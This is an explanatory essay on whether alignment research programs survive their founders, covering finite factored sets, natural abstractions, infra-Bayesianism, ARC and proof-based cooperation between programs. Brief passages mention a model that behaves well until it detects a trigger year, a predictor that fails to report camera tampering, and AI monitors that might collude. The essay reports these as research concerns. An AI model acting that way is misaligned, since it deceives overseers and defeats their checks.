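Two questions are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. *X* is before *Y* if *Y*'s history contains all of *X*'s, and strictly before if *Y*'s history also contains other factors. Suppose the factors are small/large and even/odd. Answering inner/outer requires both, so small/large is strictly before inner/outer. If the factors were even/odd and inner/outer, then inner/outer would be strictly before small/large.

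In his talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant compared a history to an event's past light cone, which contains everything that could have influenced the event. The light cone of an earlier event on the same path lies inside that of a later one. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. Each factor is the question of whether a particular cell is alive at the start. The history of a cell's state after one step consists of nine starting cells, the cell itself and its eight neighbours, and after two steps it consists of 25. The states of two cells are orthogonal if their histories don't overlap. Nothing in the example is random, so this notion of time does not need probability.

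### How an exclusive-or reveals an order

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose somebody sends a bit *X*, which is 1 in 30% of cases, and noise flips it 10% of the time. *Y* is the bit that arrives.

| | *Y* = 0 | *Y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ***X* = 0** | 63% | 7% |
| ***X* = 1** | 3% | 27% |

Someone who has only this table wants to know which bit came first. The bits are correlated, so in a causal graph with just these two nodes the arrow could point either way. Their exclusive-or, *V*, is independent of *X*, because the bits differ in 10% of cases whether *X* is 0 or 1. But *V* depends on *Y*, because the bits differ in about 5% of cases when *Y* is 0 and 21% when *Y* is 1.

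Garrabrant proves that *X* must be strictly before *Y* if *X* and *V* are orthogonal and *V* is not constant:

1. *Y* and *V* together determine *X*, so every factor in *X*'s history is in the history of *Y* or of *V*.
2. The histories of *X* and *V* have no factor in common, so all of *X*'s history must lie in *Y*'s.
3. *X* and *Y* together determine *V*, so by the same argument all of *V*'s history lies in *Y*'s too.
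4. *V* is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor, and that factor is not in *X*'s history. *Y*'s history therefore contains all of *X*'s and something more.

The conclusion holds for every factored set that could underlie the data, including larger ones with hidden structure. A causal graph could also give the right answer if someone thought to add *V* as a third node, since the data would then point to arrows from *X* and *V* into *Y*. With a factored set, nobody has to think of *V*, because the theory covers every question about the set from the start.

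Garrabrant thought the same reasoning might show which concepts are basic. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Garrabrant adapts the philosopher Nelson Goodman's words for artificial categories, "grue" and "bleen", and calls a symbol bleen if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and grue otherwise. Every symbol could also be described by its number and whether it is grue. But if the factors are colour and number, the history of grue/bleen contains both, which marks it as a derived concept.

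The inference fails if an independence is a coincidence. When *X* and *Y* are two separate fair coins, *V* is independent of each, so the argument would put each coin before the other. If the first coin is even slightly unfair, *V* depends on the second. Garrabrant had hoped to find a causal order among logical statements from the probabilities a logical inductor gives them. He expected evenly balanced cases like the two fair coins to be common there, and called them a major obstacle.

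### The fundamental theorem

Garrabrant needed a counterpart to the d-separation theorem to infer orthogonality from data. *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* if, for every value of *Z*, their histories within the corresponding part of the set share no factor.

Histories within a part need an extra rule, because learning something can make factors depend on each other. If two separate coins are known to match, anyone who sees the first also knows the second. A history that includes one of two factors linked in this way must include the other, so the history of the first coin now contains both coins.

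The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets says that *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* if and only if

$$P(x \cap z)\,P(y \cap z) = P(x \cap y \cap z)\,P(z)$$

for all answers *x*, *y* and *z* and for every probability distribution *P* that makes the factors independent. The equation is the usual definition of conditional independence, rearranged to avoid dividing by zero.

The proof turns subsets into polynomials. In the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, write *s* and *l* for small and large, and *e* and *o* for even and odd. Then 0 becomes *se*, 3 becomes *lo*, and a subset becomes the sum of its elements. The subset {0, 1} is *se* + *so*, which factors into *s*(*e* + *o*) because you can't tell from a number being small whether it is even. The subset {0, 3} is *se* + *lo*, which doesn't factor because its small number is even and its large number is odd.

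Replacing the letters with probabilities gives the probability of the subset. If the equation in the theorem holds for every choice of probabilities, it must also hold for the polynomials themselves. A polynomial breaks down into irreducible polynomials in only one way, just as a whole number breaks down into primes, and Garrabrant uses this to show that the histories share no factors.

### Expositions and a reformulation

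Other people began by explaining the theory. In May 2026 the Alignment Forum listed fifteen posts under the topic *Finite Factored Sets*. Garrabrant wrote seven, and six other people wrote the rest. Filan published two worked examples of conditional orthogonality as well as his interview, and Thomas Kehrenberg explored some toy examples. One early post, *Countably Factored Spaces*, was about infinite sets.

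In *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, Wache (2022) taught the definitions through drawings and exercises. The post is tagged MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. One reader, who recommended it to the whole site, had begun to picture a factorization as a box with many dimensions, which is also how the 2024 paper presents it. The same reader was unsure about the post's emphasis on causes rather than time, though the work later moved in that direction.

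In 2023, Mayer wrote a bachelor's thesis at the University of Kaiserslautern on causality with deterministic relationships, and at about the same time he posted a reformulation of the theory. He later wrote a master's thesis on the theory at the University of Bonn. His degree work gave him a reason to spend years on it, which few other readers had. He and Wache had both started before MIRI stopped employing its agent foundations team in 2024, so they had time to learn the framework while its creator still worked there.

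Garrabrant's theory starts with a set and asks how to factor it. Mayer's version starts with the factors and multiplies them together to get the set. This allows him to use the ordinary language of probability:

| 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Factored set | Factored space |
| Partition | Random variable |
| Factor | Background variable |
| Orthogonality | Structural independence |
| Time | Structural time |
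| Fundamental theorem | Soundness and completeness of structural independence |

The rule about tied factors is easier to state in terms of *C*, the set of outcomes that remain possible. A group of factors can be a history only if, within *C*, every combination of values the group can take occurs with every combination the other factors can take. If two coins are known to match, *C* contains only heads-heads and tails-tails. The first coin can't be a history by itself, because heads on the first never occurs with tails on the second.

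### Who did what in 2024

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, presented the new version. Four of the six authors gave MIRI as an affiliation, and the other two worked at universities. The paper includes a statement of what each of them contributed:

| Author | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Conceived and developed the framework, and found the first proof of the main theorem |
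| Matthias Mayer | Recast the ideas in the new formalism, and developed a more elegant proof |
| Magdalena Wache | Worked out the relation to causal graphs, and wrote most of the paper, including its examples, figures and links to other research |
| Leon Lang | Developed the presentation of the proof |
| Sam Eisenstat | Developed earlier ideas and examples that grew into the theory, and worked on them further with Garrabrant |
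| Holger Dell | Gave guidance and regular feedback, and edited the paper in detail |

The paper lists Garrabrant, Wache and Mayer as equal contributors, but both contributions it credits to Garrabrant had already appeared in his 2021 paper. Its contribution statement credits other people with the new definitions, the new proof and the text. The statement is explicitly incomplete, so Garrabrant may have done more. It is still stronger evidence of a handover than a list of six names, because it shows that at least two people besides Garrabrant could rework the theory, not only follow it.

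The theory grew partly out of ideas credited to Eisenstat. Garrabrant describes a year spent thinking largely by himself, but even at the start he was probably not the only person who understood where the theory came from.

Mayer's proof replaces much of the polynomial work with an argument about which factors are relevant to an event's probability. It shows that these factors are exactly the event's history. If two events are independent under every allowed distribution, no factor can be relevant to both, so their histories have no factor in common.

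Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that an independence comes from the structure if it holds under all sufficiently small changes to the factors' probabilities, so it isn't necessary to check every distribution. The independence between *V* and a fair coin fails this test.

### An average that no causal graph represents

The paper's main argument against causal graphs is about an average. Suppose two sensors measure a room's temperature, a computer averages their readings, and a display shows the average plus some random error. The obvious graph has an arrow from the readings to the average and another from the average to the display.

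Once the average is known, the readings provide no further information about the display, and the graph represents this correctly. The display also provides no further information about the average once both readings are known, because the readings determine the average. The graph does not show this second independence because it has an arrow directly from the average to the display.

No causal graph with these three nodes can match all the independences, however the arrows are drawn. If the average separates the readings from the display, and the readings separate the average from the display, then the graph must leave the display unconnected to both, even though the display depends on them.

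A factored space with three factors, one for each reading and one for the error, correctly represents both independences in this example. Given the readings, the average is constant, so its history is empty and it is structurally independent of everything, including the display. Given the average, the two readings are tied to each other but not to the error. Their history contains the two reading factors, while the display's history contains only the error, so the readings are structurally independent of the display.

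Garrabrant and colleagues give more realistic cases of the same problem. The temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and the position of an object in a photograph is a function of the pixels. Researchers usually describe each level with its own causal model and then relate the models, but a single factored space can hold both levels. A 1990 extension of d-separation allows nodes that are functions of others, but Mayer explains that it doesn't use what those functions are, whereas structural independence does.

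Every causal graph has a corresponding factored space, so nothing is lost by switching from graphs to factored spaces. For each node, the space has one factor for every combination of values the node's causes can take. If one bit causes another, for instance, there are three factors: the value of the first bit, the value the second would take if the first were 0, and the value the second would take if the first were 1. Among the graph's nodes, structural independence is equivalent to d-separation, and one node is strictly earlier than another in structural time exactly when it is an ancestor of the other.

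### What continued and what did not

Garrabrant ended his 2021 paper with a long, openly speculative list of uses for the theory, grouped under inference, infinity and embedded agency. His successors have worked on some of these uses.

| Direction in 2021 | In the 2024 paper and Mayer's own |
|---|---|
| Causes at several levels of description | The main subject of the 2024 paper |
| Working out order from data | A more general form of the exclusive-or example, but no general method |
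| Whether a computer can always tell which order follows from given independences | Neither takes it up |
| Infinite sets | Mayer proves a version of the theorem |
| Continuous time and physics | Mayer explains why it remains out of reach |
| Observation, counterfactuals and subagents | Neither takes them up |
| Causal order among logical statements | Neither takes it up |

The most progress has been on infinite sets. Garrabrant conjectured that the fundamental theorem would still hold for a finite number of factors with infinitely many possible values, but doubted that it would hold for infinitely many factors. In an infinite row of separate coins, "all heads" can have a positive probability only if the coins far along the row are almost certain to land heads, and then "all tails" has probability zero. At least one of the two events therefore always has probability zero, which makes them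 independent under every distribution, even though both depend on every coin.

Mayer avoids the problem by choosing one reference distribution and ignoring whatever has probability zero under it. With that condition, he proves the theorem for any number of factors. He also uses a two-factor example to show that no single definition of history of this kind would work for every distribution. Continuous time is harder because his method requires changing some probabilities while leaving others alone, and in a continuous-time process the probabilities at different moments depend on one another.

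Mayer also extends the exclusive-or argument to ordinary numbers. Suppose someone leaves an estate of uncertain size, giving part to a charity and the rest to a relative. If the gift to the charity is independent of the total, and this is no coincidence, then the gift is a cause of what the relative receives, directly or through other variables. The proof is almost the same, with addition in place of exclusive-or. Mayer calls this a toy setting, and it is still far from a method that could infer the order of many variables from real data.

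These papers did not extend the ideas about embedded agency, which were Garrabrant's reason for developing the theory. One of those ideas was a definition of observation. An agent observes an event if its choice cannot affect whether the event happens and if, when the event does not happen, its choice affects nothing it cares about. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, someone tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent gets a prize, but only if it would have paid on tails. Because the agent's choice about paying on tails affects what it gets on heads, by Garrabrant's definition it does not observe that the coin landed tails, even if it is looking at the coin.

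Another idea concerned counterfactuals, questions of the form "what if things had been different?" In a factored set, one can change the value of one factor and leave the others alone. If the factors are small/large and even/odd, 0 would become 2 if it were large. But there is no definite answer to what 0 would be if it were inner, because changing its size gives 2 and changing its parity gives 1, both of which are inner. Garrabrant hoped this would explain why some counterfactual questions seem clear and others do not.

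The 2024 paper mentions agents only briefly at the end, where it suggests that a theory of causes at several levels might help explain systems that model the consequences of their own actions. It also mentions interpreting neural networks as an application of interest, but doesn't develop the idea. Mayer's paper has no section on agents. Both later papers are mainly about probability, which Garrabrant had hardly planned to use.

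The audience is probably one reason for the change. The 2024 paper addresses people who already use causal graphs, and Mayer lists it as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*. These readers could use structural independence without caring about embedded agents, so the framework has more potential users than it had within agent foundations. But these new users would have no particular reason to return to Garrabrant's original questions.

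### Work in 2025 and 2026

The successors' latest results seem to be in the April 2025 version of Mayer's paper. It ends with six directions for further work and two conjectures, so the framework has a list of open questions from someone other than its creator. The most accessible direction is probably an extension to factors that depend on earlier ones, as each step of a random walk depends on the last. Mayer thinks the whole theory very likely carries over, because the existing proofs seem to use only properties that still hold.

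Outsiders are working on similar problems, apparently without using factored spaces. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) starts from a complaint much like Garrabrant's, that it is odd to need probability to explain causality when causality also exists in systems with no randomness. It explains d-separation in purely deterministic terms. Mayer proposes connecting his theory to *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025), by Richardson, Peters and Halpern, which uses a generalized kind of graph to describe sets of probability distributions. There is no sign yet that they are interested in his theory.

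The theory of structural independence is not very active, but a year or two without a new result is not long in mathematics, so it is too early to call it dormant. Its progress beyond the 2024 paper has so far depended mainly on Mayer. The questions about embedded agency have had much less attention. Garrabrant's successors have not published on them, and he seems to have published nothing new on them since he turned to other subjects in 2022.

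## What leaves with the architect that the papers do not hold

Wache and Mayer may have left Garrabrant's questions about embedded agency alone simply because they were more interested in probability. They may also have lacked unwritten knowledge, which is what an architect knows about a framework that its papers and posts do not record. Someone who thinks this knowledge decides a program's fate could argue as follows:

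1. Progress on a research program requires an intuition about where to look next.
2. Few people have such an intuition, and those who do have different ones.
3. Papers record results but not the intuitions that led to them.
4. So a program stalls when its architect leaves.

The conclusion could be false even if everything before it is true, because an architect may pass the intuition on to somebody before leaving.

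### Why leaders rarely join one another

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that intuitions of this kind are necessary and rare. He noticed that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. Whenever someone arrived with the vision and drive to lead research, they set off in a new direction. His examples were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, none of whom, as he saw it, sped up the others' work. He guessed that assistants and a few like-minded colleagues could double the speed of one such person. He had also tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to pursue the same direction, and none worked. He did not describe these attempts, so it is hard to tell why they failed.

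Soares's explanation is that there are many possible approaches, and most people cannot make progress without an intuition to guide them. A newcomer who has such an intuition will probably have a new one. If every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of study, recruiting more leaders would not bring the solution any closer, because the first to start would still finish first. Soares thought this was a healthy way for a field to grow, but worrying for a field that may not have 30 years.

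Soares was explaining why the field is slow, not predicting what happens when somebody leaves it. His examples show that leaders rarely join one another, but they don't show that leaders couldn't. A researcher who understood everyone else's ideas perfectly might still pursue a promising idea of their own, and would have good reasons to, including the credit. Soares also allowed that a leader sometimes finds one or two people who see things similarly enough to speed up the work. Judging from a distance, he thought Kosoy had found one in Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor.

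One person who replied to Soares described nearly the opposite pattern. In many new fields, they said, the founders' ideas are so compelling that talented young people adopt them and add details, and serious criticism takes 20 or 30 years to appear. An architect in such a field would have plenty of followers, but whether any of them could lead would depend on how much of the architect's thinking they had learned.

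### What mathematicians know and do not write down

*On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (Thurston, 1994) is the best-known account of unwritten knowledge in mathematics. In it, the Fields Medalist William Thurston argued that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of the people working on a topic, and that the documents supporting it are "not really primary". For example, mathematicians may think of a derivative as a slope, a speed, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what the curve looks like under a strong microscope. The differences between these ways of thinking start to disappear when somebody writes down the formal definition.

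Thurston observed that one specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in a few minutes. A talk on it to a group of specialists takes an hour, and the 15- or 20-page paper takes hours or days to read. In conversation people draw, gesture and ask about whatever they don't follow. A reader from outside the field has only the formal part of the paper, but when Thurston read a paper in his own field, he looked for the thoughts "between the lines". Once he had found them, he often felt that it would be easier to write out the formal part himself than to read it.

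Thurston had seen one subject lose its researchers and another flourish. The first was foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about them and published the most important, in a conventional style that assumed a background many readers lacked. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Students stopped coming, and he soon turned to other interests, though he believed many approachable questions remained. Two decades later, he thought few people understood foliations nearly as well as specialists had at the time.

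Thurston then worked on three-dimensional spaces and conjectured that all of them can be built from pieces with a few standard geometries. After proving a large part of this geometrization conjecture, he put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he found he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, while for other parts it was the other way round. There were also parts that nobody there could follow, even with an hour. He was slow to publish his proofs, which left other people room to find their own and get credit for them, and the subject thrived. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by a different method, much as Thurston had expected.

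Mathematicians left the study of foliations while Thurston was still proving theorems about them, so an architect's departure can't have been the cause. He blamed the difficulty of learning from his papers and said there was nothing in the subject for others to gain. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) similarly suggests that mathematicians choose problems on which they can expect a "contact of minds" with an audience. People may leave a subject because they would be lonely there, even if they know enough to continue.

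*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was defending his own work, after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used geometrization as an example in an article critical of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his reply but complained that it drew attention away from the written record, which they considered the ultimate goal of proof. *As Thurston Says* (Hanna and Larvor, 2020) warns against drawing general conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions about their own practice vary and change.

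Thurston found it hard to write a document about geometry that reflected how people think, but he had the impression that documents in some algebraic fields come much closer. This may be one reason Mayer could master Garrabrant's main proof, which is about polynomials. Thurston's view of how knowledge disappears applies to both kinds of field. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes a 2010 post in which he wrote that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians". In a longer extract in *Thurston's Paean*, he explains that experts die, retire or change subjects and forget, and that turning ideas into symbols is much easier than recovering ideas from symbols.

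### Learning natural abstractions from John Wentworth

Wentworth's natural abstractions program is about whether the physical world makes some concepts useful to almost any mind, human, alien or artificial. If it does, people might be able to find those concepts inside an AI system and make the right ones its goal.

The program's main mathematical idea so far is the natural latent. For two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, a natural latent $\Lambda$ is a variable that approximately meets two conditions:

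$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Under the first condition, anyone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about one part from the other. Under the second, either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$. For example, $\Lambda$ could be the temperature of a gas in a closed box. Either half of the box gives nearly the same temperature, and once that is known, the details of one half give almost no information about the other. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) explains why this doesn't depend on the observer. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so before long only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help with prediction, even for a superintelligence.

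Wentworth publishes an update on the program every year, and the 2025 update lists what he still wants to know. For example, natural latents may show which variables belong in a law about gases or circuits, but little about the law itself. He understands even less about how a neural network comes to represent patterns in the world. His main aim now is to find the program's next mathematical foothold, and he writes that he does not yet know what it will look like.

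In January 2026 Gretta Duleba, who had managed MIRI's communications team, began working with Wentworth full time. A few hours of his explanations gave her about a week of material to study. She found that he had many ideas and ways of thinking he had never properly written down, and she planned to write them up and publish them that year. She saw this as preparation for research, but knew that writing out background assumptions sometimes exposes a missing or slightly wrong piece. None of the write-ups seems to have appeared yet.

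Duleba's week of study is only a rough measure of what Wentworth had left unwritten, because she came from software engineering and had to fill gaps in her own background, as any newcomer to a mathematical subject must. Her account is better evidence that a few hours of an architect's time can save a learner from reconstructing ideas that no document contains, but only while the architect is willing to explain them.

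Other people have tried to learn the program with less of his help, and they were able to reconstruct its theorems and judge them. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) summarized the program's claims and formally proved several of its results, including the Telephone Theorem, which says that information can travel far through a system only if the system approximately conserves it. They also criticized the program's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

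Newcomers have more trouble understanding what the theorems are supposed to achieve. Robert Adragna, a fellow at the agent foundations group Dovetail, has been trying to work out the background assumptions. Adragna notes that what all dogs have in common may be a natural latent, but so may what any particular group of dogs has in common. Ten dogs form more than a thousand such groups. A theory of the concepts an AI system will learn has to explain why the system would learn "dog" and not the concepts for these other groups.

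Wentworth gives some of his answers only when people ask. In an exchange headed *The conversation*, someone wanted to read more about how natural abstractions depend on a person's goals. Wentworth replied that he had no write-up, but explained that pressure would still be a natural concept even for someone who cared about the exact position of a single particle. *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* began when a grant evaluator turned questions about Wentworth's funding application into a public dialogue so that others could learn from the answers.

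Soares also studied Wentworth's work, and by 2023 he had concluded that its technical ideas were oversold, although he thought Wentworth had some fine intuitions. The most valuable part of the program may not have reached him, or he may have understood it well and found less in it than Wentworth hoped. Appeals to unwritten knowledge are risky because people can use them to excuse any disappointing theory, claiming it has merits that critics cannot check.

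### Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other. Its infra-Bayesian part deals with agents that cannot describe their world exactly, so each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set.

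For example, suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 30% and 60%. In the worst case, a ticket that pays $10 on heads is worth $3, and one that pays $10 on tails is worth $4. These values add up to $7, but the tickets are worth $10 together because one of them is certain to pay. The $3 difference comes from what the agent doesn't know about the coin. If it had a single probability for heads, the separate values would also add up to $10.

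Appel is more than an assistant. He and Kosoy wrote *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, one of the program's main outputs in Arb Research's review of 2025. Regret is the difference between what an agent earns while learning and what it could have earned by acting as well as possible from the start. The names on the paper are in alphabetical order, so Appel's being first doesn't show who led the work.

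The same review estimates that the program has the equivalent of three full-time researchers, and names Gergely Szücs as well as Kosoy and Appel. It also lists a paper by Kosoy alone, an introduction by Brittany Gelb, and Marcus Ogren's variant of one of the program's theories. So several people can explain or extend infra-Bayesianism. The program also has four funders, so it could probably survive losing one.

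It is harder to say whether Appel has become a second leader, because a list of publications doesn't show who chooses the next question. Kosoy is still there, so nobody has had to choose the research questions without her. The program's bus factor is probably at least two for proving new results, but it may still be one for setting direction.

### The Alignment Research Center without Paul Christiano

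The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, tries to explain what a neural network does by analysing its internal workings instead of running it many times. It hopes to use these explanations to predict how models will behave in new situations, and then to train them against dangerous behaviour before it occurs.

An earlier ARC project had a more philosophical starting point. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates it with a system trained to predict security-camera footage. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the system may predict normal footage even though it has the information to tell that something is wrong. ARC wanted a way to make the system report the tampering. The visitor who wrote the account found the research problem sensible but couldn't think of experiments to run on existing models.

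Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* records. He later wrote in a MATS profile that he had "previously" run ARC. ARC's theory team had paused hiring in January 2024. If a program stalls without its architect, ARC's should have stalled when he left.

In the Alignment Research Center's *ARC progress update* (2025), Eric Neyman wrote that ARC's theory was advancing faster than at any time since he first came as an intern in 2022. He gave most of the credit to a new, more specific goal of estimating what a network will do at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs.

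A simple program shows why this could help with safety. Suppose it sounds an alarm only if 30 fair coins all land heads. In a million test runs, the chance of hearing the alarm even once is about one in a thousand. Someone who reads the program can calculate the probability of an alarm on each run as $1/2^{30}$, or about one in a billion. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) applied the idea to rare failures of AI systems, such as a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team compared several methods on small language models with one to four layers.

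Neyman was judging his own organization, and progress on theory is hard to measure. Christiano was also still involved to some extent, since one of the Alignment Research Center's posts from before his return describes joint work with him and four others. Even so, the new goal is strong evidence against the idea that a program stalls without its architect. Even if Christiano helped to find it, a team he no longer ran adopted it and made progress on it. That required judgment about what to try next, which is supposed to be the hardest thing to replace.

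The papers were also incomplete at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer explains that the research had changed a great deal over about 15 months, and that the two most recent public overviews left out much of what had become central. For more than a year, outsiders could not have learned the current program from those overviews. But several people at ARC worked on it together every day, so the knowledge did not depend on Christiano's presence. Garrabrant, by contrast, did much of his thinking about finite factored sets alone.

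Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he describes the program as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, which he considers less likely than not, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, so if training can find a network that works, a similar search can find the explanation. ARC cannot yet explain even its simplest test networks to its own standard, and he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

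His return makes it harder to tell how ARC would have done in the long run without him. He planned to focus on its research for six months, but a month later he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If these duties take more of his time, ARC will have to rely on Hilton and the others again.

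## Whether dormant frameworks are revived

Publications on a framework can stop because it is finished, because another theory has absorbed it, because a better one has superseded it, or because researchers have abandoned it with its questions still open. Only abandoned frameworks are dormant and can therefore be revived.

| Reason for silence | Test |
|---|---|
| Finished | Somebody has correctly answered the open questions its authors listed |
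| Absorbed | People still work on those questions with the framework's ideas, but under another name |
| Superseded | A newer theory answers the same questions at least as well |
| Abandoned | The questions are open and still make sense, and nobody is publishing on them |

Whether a framework has been superseded can depend on the question it is used for. Finite factored sets, for example, superseded Cartesian frames as an account of time, but perhaps not as an account of agents. The other three tests also have hard cases, which come up in the two best candidates for a revival in agent foundations.

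### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players seem bound to defect and get nothing.

This changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. No other program could exploit it, but it would also defect against a version of itself with one extra space in the code.

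*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) aims to make cooperation depend on what the other program does rather than how it is written. Its simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

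When two FairBots meet, the outcome is less obvious because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, which made the five-and-ten agent take the $5, shows that both FairBots cooperate. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates", let *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □ mean "there is a proof that".

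1. If there is a proof of *A*, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □*A* implies *B*. In the same way, □*B* implies *A*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" gives a proof of each, so □(*A* and *B*) implies *A* and *B*.
3. Peano arithmetic can itself prove the implication in step 2, because it follows from how the programs work.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "*A* and *B*". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

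Vladimir Slepnev had already proved this in a draft he never published. The argument works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could safely defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, this means proving that FairBot's search for a proof would fail. Peano arithmetic can't prove that any such search fails, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore makes this second check in Peano arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

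This work began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. The 2014 paper ends with five open problems:

- whether there is a sensible definition of the best program of this kind;
- how to study programs that reason about all possible opponents at once;
- what happens in games with several good outcomes;
- what happens if programs use probabilities instead of proofs;
- how coalitions would bargain when there are more than two players.

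### Later work on FairBot

The original FairBot may search forever for a proof. Andrew Critch, whom Barasz and colleagues had thanked for comments, addressed this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). He proved that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a new list of open problems. Caspar Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) showed that programs that search for proofs can cooperate with programs that simulate their opponents.

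By then, work on "modal agents", the 2014 name for programs like FairBot, had become part of a larger subject that researchers called open-source game theory. Someone who searched only for the older name could easily have concluded that the work had stopped.

The latest results are from November 2026. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled a problem from the 2022 list, which was to work out what happens when a length-limited FairBot meets its mirror image. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, while the mirror image cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

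The solution uses the fact that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels. Swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns the statement FairBot tries to prove into the one its mirror image tries to prove, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and the mirror image would defect, contradicting FairBot's proof that the mirror image would cooperate. So both searches fail, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates.

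Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper's analysis of a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell had expected the program to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everybody if the limit on proof length is high enough. A proof of the quoted sentence would make the program defect, which would make the sentence true because its "if" part would be false. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. The five-and-ten agent went wrong in much the same way.

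A third result concerns PrudentBot. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to carry over to programs with limited searches, given suitable limits. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot with the same limit on both of its checks. Whether two copies cooperate depends on how long a proof must be to show that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, which is an unsolved problem in logic. This shows that the choice of limits matters, but it doesn't refute the 2014 expectation, because other limits might work.

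All these results are formalized in Lean, in about 159,000 lines of code that took about two months to develop. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks every proof, so a reader needs to study only ten basic definitions to understand what the theorems mean. The work also removed Critch's assumption that a formal system can verify a proof with work proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough. Separately, A. M. Berns formalized the 2014 programs, whose searches have no limit.

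A formalization is not in itself a revival, since it may only confirm what people already knew. This one came with new results, but the subject had hardly been dormant. The longest gap in this sequence of work was the six years between Critch's 2016 paper and the 2022 list of problems, and Critch published a journal article on his theorem in 2019. None of the 2014 authors took part in the formalization. Duclaux and most of the coauthors work at ETH Zürich. They continued the theory as outsiders, working from its publications, because they worry that AI systems meant to check one another will collude instead. The Alignment Project, the UK government program that Irving's former team ran, paid for the work.

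However, they mostly answered questions from 2022 and solved none of the five problems from 2014. Levine describes a rival approach in which programs simulate each other but occasionally act without simulating, so the simulations end. This research is relevant to the problem about probabilities. The test of abandonment is hard to apply to the problem of defining the best program, because people may have left that problem alone for lack of a good answer. Barasz and colleagues had already shown that whenever two of their programs behave differently, a third program cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no program can do best against every opponent.

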